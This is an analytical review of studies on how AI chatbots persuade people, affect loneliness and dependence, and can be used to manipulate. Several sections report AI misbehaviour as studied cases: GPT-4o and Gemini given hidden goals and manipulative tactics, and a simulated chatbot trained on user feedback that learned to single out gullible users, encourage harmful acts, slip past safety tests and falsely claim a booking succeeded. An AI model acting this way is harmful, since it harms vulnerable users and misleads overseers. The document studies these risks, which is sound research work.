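Orchinik and Rand cite two studies as evidence that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it. One is the *Nature* election study, where trust ranked first among the traits in Canada but not in Poland. In the other, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, now an old model, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average.

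Other results don't show the same pattern. Aldahoul and colleagues planned to test six moderators, including trust in LLMs, and found no sign that trust mattered. In the LLMimic experiment, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 1.18 times the odds of being persuaded (0.94 to 1.48). At that rate, someone who answers 6 has 1.6 times the odds of someone who answers 3, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.2. That interval is so wide that trust could be irrelevant or one of the best predictors available.

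The type of claim may explain some of the disagreement. Participants have to decide whether to believe a chatbot when it says a document is a forgery, but they can judge much of its argument for denser housing without trusting it. If this explanation is right, trust should matter more in conversations about facts than in those about policy. Researchers could check this by having the same people take part in both kinds.

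Experiments that change what people believe about an AI show causes more clearly. The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested lowered persuasion by 2.06 points but lowered general trust in generative AI by only 0.83 points on a 0–100 scale (95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). Lower general trust can't have been the main reason persuasion fell. If it were, each one-point fall in trust would have to reduce persuasion by about 2.5 points, so two people 40 points apart in trust would differ by about 100 points in how far their views moved. Even if trust fell by 2.35 points, the same two people would differ by 35 points, about four times the average change in views.

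People's beliefs about an AI's aims seem to matter more. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT became less persuasive when people heard that it was politically biased. Learning only that a message comes from an AI appears to have little effect on its persuasiveness. Fan and colleagues point to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025).

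A person can trust AI in general and still discount a chatbot that has an obvious motive. But general trust may help predict whose views change most when the motive is hidden, as it is in most of these experiments. To test whether this is because trusting people assume the AI is neutral, researchers could measure participants' general trust and warn a random subset about the chatbot's motive. If the warning removes most of the extra change in trusting people's views, that assumption probably caused it.

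### Moving towards true and false answers

Anyone who learns something from a chatbot has been persuaded by it, so a trait associated with larger changes in belief isn't necessarily a weakness. In the 2024 conspiracy dialogues, trusting people whose beliefs changed more were giving up a false belief more readily. In Costello and colleagues' *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a larger change means accepting a false belief more readily.

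The quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues measured how persuasion moved the same people toward both right and wrong answers. They recruited 1,242 people in the United States, some as persuaders and some as quiz takers. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software decided at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers had a reason to resist bad advice because the most accurate of them won a bonus.

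People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. In preregistered comparisons, the AI raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer (95% confidence interval about 8 to 16) and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one (about 10 to 20). The two effects didn't differ significantly in size, so on average people showed little ability to tell good advice from bad.

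Individual results varied widely. Some people never followed the AI to a wrong answer, and others followed it every time. Part of this is chance, because each person faced only about five questions of each type. The expected amount of chance variation is easy to estimate for a score made up of right and wrong answers, and subtracting it from the published figures gives a rough idea of how much people really differed:

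| Condition | Average accuracy | Published standard deviation | Expected from chance alone | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | 18.1 | 14.5 | 11 |
| AI argues for the right answer | 82.4% | 20.3 | 18.2 | 9 |
| AI argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 31.2 | 23.8 | 20 |

(Variances subtract, not standard deviations, so the last column is $\sqrt{18.1^2 - 14.5^2}$ and so on.)

The differences between people nearly doubled when the AI argued for wrong answers, but not when it argued for right ones. This suggests that misleading advice affects some people much more than others. However, a third of people got every question right when the AI argued for right answers, and that ceiling would hide some of the variation between them and others in that condition.

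The extra variation doesn't have to come from a lasting trait. Someone who catches the AI in a falsehood on the second question may ignore it for the remaining eight, while an equally sceptical person who gets harder questions by chance may keep believing it. Consistent with this, the AI's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each question. Researchers could separate luck from susceptibility by looking only at the first misleading question each person faced, or by giving the same people a second quiz on another day with a persuader that appears to be new.

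Testing only one direction can also put quite different people in the same group. Here are three imaginary types, with effects on accuracy in percentage points:

| Type of person | AI argues for the right answer | AI argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the AI whatever it claims | +20 | −25 |
| Checks the AI's claims well | +20 | −5 |
| Ignores the AI | +5 | −5 |

An experiment that uses only true claims would class people who are persuaded by both true and false claims with people who are persuaded only by true ones, although only the first group is in danger from a dishonest chatbot. If the experiment used only false claims, it would class the second group with people who are persuaded by neither, and who therefore miss out on good advice. High trust in AI probably goes with being persuaded by both kinds of claim, and good knowledge of the subject with being persuaded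 only by true ones. If so, trust should increase both effects, while knowledge should protect mainly against false claims. People who already know the right answer also have little to gain from hearing it.

Researchers can't sort people this way as easily in political attitude experiments because a view on housing has no right answer, although the claims used to support it can be true or false. In the Levers study, telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information cut the share of its claims rated accurate from 78% to 62%. Researchers could randomly give people an accurate or an inaccurate version of the same argument, then compare the two effects among people with high and low trust in AI.

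Comparing how misleading advice affects people with more and less subject knowledge requires a larger sample than the quiz had. With 354 people who faced the AI and 180 who worked alone, a median split on knowledge could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points or more, which is large relative to the overall effect of 15 points.

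## Reading the evidence on isolation, distress and manipulation

Studies of isolation, distress and manipulation often measure outcomes other than opinions, such as how lonely people feel after a month, how much they depend on a chatbot, or whether they choose an option that would harm them. These outcomes are closer to harm than those of most attitude experiments, but they may not tell us who is easily persuaded. A trait such as loneliness could predict dependence on a chatbot without predicting whether the chatbot's arguments change someone's opinions.

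### What loneliness can be in a study

Loneliness can be a moderator, but it is also an outcome if using a chatbot makes people more or less lonely. It can also be the reason people use the chatbot, which makes ordinary usage data hard to interpret.

Suppose some people score 3 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 and talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, while everyone else scores 2 and talks for 5 minutes. Heavy users are then a point lonelier than light users, even if the chatbot affects nobody. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes this gap but can't account for what happens later. Someone whose marriage breaks down in the second week may become lonelier and so talk to the chatbot more.

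Researchers can test whether loneliness moderates a treatment's effect with the same kind of regression they use for any other trait. The coefficient on loneliness, $\lambda$, measures how outcomes differ between more and less lonely people in the comparison condition. The interaction coefficient, $\delta$, measures whether the treatment affects lonely people more. A trait can have a large $\lambda$ and a $\delta$ of zero. For example, lonely people will usually still be lonelier than others a month later, whatever chatbot they use. Several "risk factors" in this literature are estimates of $\lambda$, but readers could easily mistake them for estimates of $\delta$.

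### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned a third of the participants to type, a third to talk to a neutral voice and a third to talk to a more expressive one. Within each group, they also randomly assigned people to discuss anything they liked, a personal topic set each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or a non-personal topic set each day, which made nine arms in total.

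Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). On average, people finished the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. All nine arms used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible reasons.

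The trial produced many other results, and random assignment supports only some of them:

| Comparison | Did chance decide who was in each group? | Reported coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive voice or text | Yes, but the analysis adjusts for daily use | Dependence −0.11 |
| Personal topics or free choice | Yes, with the same adjustment | Dependence −0.06, loneliness +0.03 |
| More or less daily use | No | Dependence +0.10, loneliness +0.03 |
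| More or less trust in the chatbot | No | Dependence +0.13 |
| Stronger or weaker tendency to become attached to others | No | Loneliness +0.11 |

The adjustment for daily use weakens even the randomised comparisons, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. Participants with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any effect the voice had by keeping them talking. If the coefficient of 0.10 is per minute and reflects a real effect of use, the extra 1.8 minutes would raise dependence by 0.18 points, more than cancelling the voice's 0.11-point benefit. Comparing the groups without adjusting for use would show the overall effect of giving people one version or the other.

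The results for daily use are the most likely to alarm people and the hardest to interpret. Average daily use ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28, and heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent, even after adjusting for their starting scores. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more.

Fang and colleagues measured trust at the end of the month, when people who had come to depend on ChatGPT may have trusted it more as a result. The trial therefore doesn't show that trusting people become dependent on chatbots. They also took the starting measure of dependence after a week of use, so it may already include some of the chatbot's effect.

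Fang and colleagues did measure attachment tendency at the start, and it predicted loneliness. But this is an estimate of $\lambda$. People who attach strongly to others might become lonelier over any four weeks, and the study had no chatbot-free group to check this against. People who had used companion chatbots before also ended up more dependent (+0.12), perhaps because of those earlier habits or whatever led them to companion chatbots. Fang and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say they can't establish causes.

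The trial does include some estimates of $\delta$, because Fang and colleagues also tested whether the effects of voice and topic varied with people's starting scores. Among people who were already more dependent after the first week, and so seemed most at risk, those who used the more human-sounding expressive voice ended up less dependent than those who typed (an interaction of −0.13).

Another of these tests comes close to measuring isolation. Fang and colleagues report that personal conversations reduced socialising among people who socialised little to begin with (−0.04, P = 0.02). The negative sign is puzzling, because if they coded this interaction in the same way as the one for dependence, it would mean that personal conversations reduced socialising more among people who socialised *a lot*. With an effect this small and so many tests, neither interpretation is firm evidence about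 isolated people.

The effect of giving people a chatbot voice of the opposite gender is one of the larger coefficients and deserves more attention than it has had. In the voice arms, the researchers randomly gave people a voice resembling a man's or a woman's. Those whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender finished lonelier (+0.17) and more dependent (+0.16). Fang and colleagues list this mismatch among participants' characteristics, but it was random, so the result is better evidence of a cause than the results for trust or attachment. It still came from an exploratory search and needs repeating.

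### A month with a friendlier AI

The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a larger trial that varied how strongly the AI encouraged participants to form a relationship with it. The trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), used a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers applied to the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the pattern made the AI warmer and more likely to talk about itself, and subtracting it made the AI colder and more formal. Participants can't easily talk the AI out of its assigned manner, which is an advantage over written instructions.

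The main study recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of warmth, to emotional or political topics, and to an AI with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking AI compared with relationship-avoiding AI |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 points |
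| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5) |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Attachment was highest with a moderately warm AI, not the warmest one. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations, −0.11 to −0.01).

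That difference may mean that emotional conversations lacked a benefit that political ones had, rather than that they hurt anyone. Kirk and colleagues also ran a separate study in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. People who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than this group, and people who discussed their feelings for a month had about the same. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the ones within each study.

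An average effect of zero on emotional health is compatible with harm to a minority. If the warmer AI worsened the emotional health of 5% of people by one standard deviation and affected nobody else, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just inside the confidence interval.

Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness, social contact, depression and anxiety before the first conversation, so their data are well suited to testing whether lonely people respond differently, but the article's main text reports no such test. Even this large trial would not reliably detect a moderate difference between the loneliest fifth of participants and everyone else. Judging by the confidence interval for future companionship, the smallest difference it could reliably detect on that outcome is about 9 points, which is more than the average effect. For emotional health, the smallest detectable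 difference would be about 0.18 standard deviations.

The researchers looked for individuals who seemed to be developing a dependency. For each person, they estimated whether liking for the AI and sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose or fell over the weeks. For 23% of people, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency.

The 23% of people who came to both miss the AI more and like it less is much less striking given the overall trends. Overall, 68% of people came to miss the AI more and 41% came to like it less, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were independent. With few measurements per person, ordinary fluctuation is also enough to put some people in this group.

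The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, because fluctuation should affect both groups alike. The relationship-seeking AI put about 4 more people in every 100 into the dependency group than the relationship-avoiding one did (P = 0.025). Combining a warm AI with emotional topics added about 9 in every 100 (P = 0.002). Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count a difference in only one direction as evidence. Standard two-sided tests would roughly double these P values, making the result for warmth alone borderline but leaving the result for the combination fairly strong.

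These results show that the AI's manner affected how many people fitted the pattern, but they don't show who those people were. The extra 9 might have been lonely people or a cross-section of the sample.

### AI that is told to manipulate

In manipulation experiments, researchers give the AI a hidden goal and count how often people make the choice the AI favours. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help, the manipulative version secretly earned points for steering people towards a harmful option, and the third version had the same goal as the manipulative one, plus a list of psychological tactics.

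Each participant faced three imaginary situations, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. In the conflict with a friend, a harmful option might be to withdraw or to take all the blame. Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten turns with the AI, and then rated the options again.

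In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative AI, 41.5% with the AI that had a list of tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial situations, they switched in about 60% of cases with the two manipulative versions. The figure for the neutral AI is 35.8% in the abstract of the paper's February 2025 version and 28.3% in its results, but the gap is large either way. Most participants still called the manipulative versions helpful.

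The percentages are shares of decisions, not of people. They are consistent with each group having between 37 and 41 people who made three decisions each, so an unusually suggestible person could contribute up to three harmful switches. A rate of 42% could mean that most people gave in about once, or that about four in ten gave in every time. Sabour and colleagues could show which is true by reporting how many people made zero, one, two or three harmful switches with each version of the AI.

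They also looked for traits linked with worse choices:

| Situations | Trait linked with worse choices | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Lower self-esteem | 0.03 |
| Financial | Being unemployed instead of working full-time | 0.08 |
| Financial | Greater trust in AI | 0.09 |
| Emotional | Less concern with returning favours and following social norms | 0.008 |
| Emotional | Stronger emotional commitment to others | 0.08 |

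Only two of these five links are statistically significant at the 5% level, and they came from a long questionnaire about personality, background and attitudes. The questionnaire's short measure of social support is the closest this study comes to measuring isolation, but Sabour and colleagues don't list it among the traits linked with worse choices.

They report a single coefficient for each trait, not how it differed between the neutral and manipulative versions, so people with low self-esteem might make worse financial choices with any AI, or with none. The experiment was also too small to settle the question. If researchers split the people in the emotional situations into two equal groups by some trait, they could reliably detect a difference in the effect of manipulation only if it was at least about 25 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the average effect of 29 points.

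For safety, the researchers excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions or were having treatment. That was sensible, but it removed many of the people usually thought of as vulnerable.

Google DeepMind ran a much bigger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In another, they kept the hidden goal but told the model not to deceive anyone. People in the comparison group turned over cards with one-sided information instead of talking to an AI.

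The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale:

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its public policy replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. But this made little difference to how many people changed sides, except in the health conversations. The comparison group read one-sided persuasive cards, so the results on changing sides measure the AI's effect relative to those cards. The health cards contained supposed customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the AI looks weaker on health.

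The researchers also recorded which tactics were associated with changes of mind. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. These appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Researchers would have to assign the tactics at random to find out which.

The study concludes that results from one country may not apply in another. That may be true, but its tests don't compare the AI's effect between countries. For each outcome, the tests combine everyone in a country, including people who only read the cards, and compare the totals. Suppose 30% of Indian participants and 10% of British ones donate whatever they have seen. The test would find a large difference between the countries, even though the AI had no effect in either. Like Sabour's trait results, this difference is $\lambda$, not $\delta$. Researchers could estimate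 $\delta$ from the same data by calculating the AI's effect in each country and testing the difference.

The study's list of significance tests covers conditions and countries, not personal traits. Participants answered questions about their financial knowledge, AI literacy and attitudes to AI, but only after the conversation. A short chat is unlikely to change whether someone understands compound interest, so financial knowledge might still be a reasonable moderator. Attitudes to AI are a riskier choice, since talking to an AI may have just changed them.

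### A model that singled out the gullible

In the experiments so far, the people differed but the AI had the same instructions for all of them. An AI might also learn to treat people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation how this could happen. The trained model, Llama-3-8B, is now old and very small, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that model.

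The researchers studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot to win its users' approval. They used a language model to simulate the users and give each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot on that feedback, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

In one set of conversations, the simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

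This would barely show in an average. If the chatbot gave harmful advice to every gameable user and nobody else, 98% of its conversations would look fine. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. In a persuasion experiment, a group this small would barely change the average effect, even if its members' views shifted a lot.

Isolated people may change their views more than others in an experiment because they are more susceptible, which is the usual explanation, or because the AI noticed signs of isolation and argued differently with them. Researchers could check by showing identical messages to isolated and well-connected people. If isolated people still changed their views more, the AI's treatment of them couldn't be the only reason.

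Williams and colleagues found that standard safety tests didn't reliably catch their manipulative models, which often scored no worse than before on tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

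A simulation like this can show that a training method can produce targeting, but not how many real users are gameable or whether a chatbot could recognise them. Williams and colleagues made recognition fairly easy, because when they generated a gameable user's background, they asked for a hint that the person was "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist". Real people may give weaker or misleading hints. The users were simulated, so the study also couldn't measure whether anyone's mind changed.

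Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small share of real users give feedback that rewards harm. They expect this because people like agreement, may rate a reply before its bad consequences appear, and can't see everything the chatbot does. In another of their simulations, the chatbot learned to say it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because the user couldn't tell.

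In a later trial with real users, Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one after the first conversation, but only about 4 points more after the twentieth. A company that trained on first impressions would overestimate how much people like a warm AI in the long run. The steering that made the AI warmer also made it more sycophantic. These results support the idea that early feedback can reward the wrong things, but the researchers did not train a model on the ratings, and they set the AI's level of warmth in advance instead of letting it vary its warmth from user to user.

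In Google DeepMind's study, Gemini also talked to language models playing people with high or low expertise and high or low resistance. When told to manipulate, it used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to these simulated people, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real ones. If simulated users draw out about twice as much manipulation as real ones, rates from simulations are a poor guide to rates in actual use.

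### What usage logs add

Logs of ordinary conversations include people who would never join a paid survey, and researchers can study them without having to put them at risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for signs of *disempowerment*, such as conversations that could seriously distort someone's view of reality, and for factors that might make it worse.

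About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. The paper estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 such conversations daily, and about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Actual disempowerment seemed to be less common than the potential for it.

A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about three with a severely vulnerable user, which is partly why small experiments provide so little evidence about severe cases. Risk also differs widely between subjects. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations but carried minimal risk. The overall rate of severe reality-distortion potential is about 1 in 1,300, but if none of the 76,000 cases came from software development, the rate among the remaining conversations would be about 1 in 800.

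The share of conversations can differ from the share of people, however. If severely vulnerable people use a chatbot three times as often as others, they could account for 1 in 300 conversations but only about 1 in 900 users. Detection errors can also distort the count. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, nearly a third of the conversations it counted as severe would be false alarms.

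*Who's in Charge?* also reports that disempowerment is more common when factors such as vulnerability are present. Vulnerable people may be easier to mislead, but they may also bring up riskier subjects or already hold distorted beliefs that the chatbot goes along with. Someone who tells Claude about a conspiracy among the neighbours may have believed in it for years. Chat logs don't show what people would have believed or done without the chatbot.

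A company could learn more about causes by randomly giving users one of two versions of its chatbot and comparing how often severe cases occur. If the normal rate is 1 in 300, detecting a 10% increase would take about half a million conversations with each version, and more if the same people appear repeatedly. That is far more than any survey experiment could collect, but the Claude analysis covered 1.5 million conversations from a single week. To find out whether one version affected isolated people most, the company would also need to know who was isolated before they started using the chatbot.
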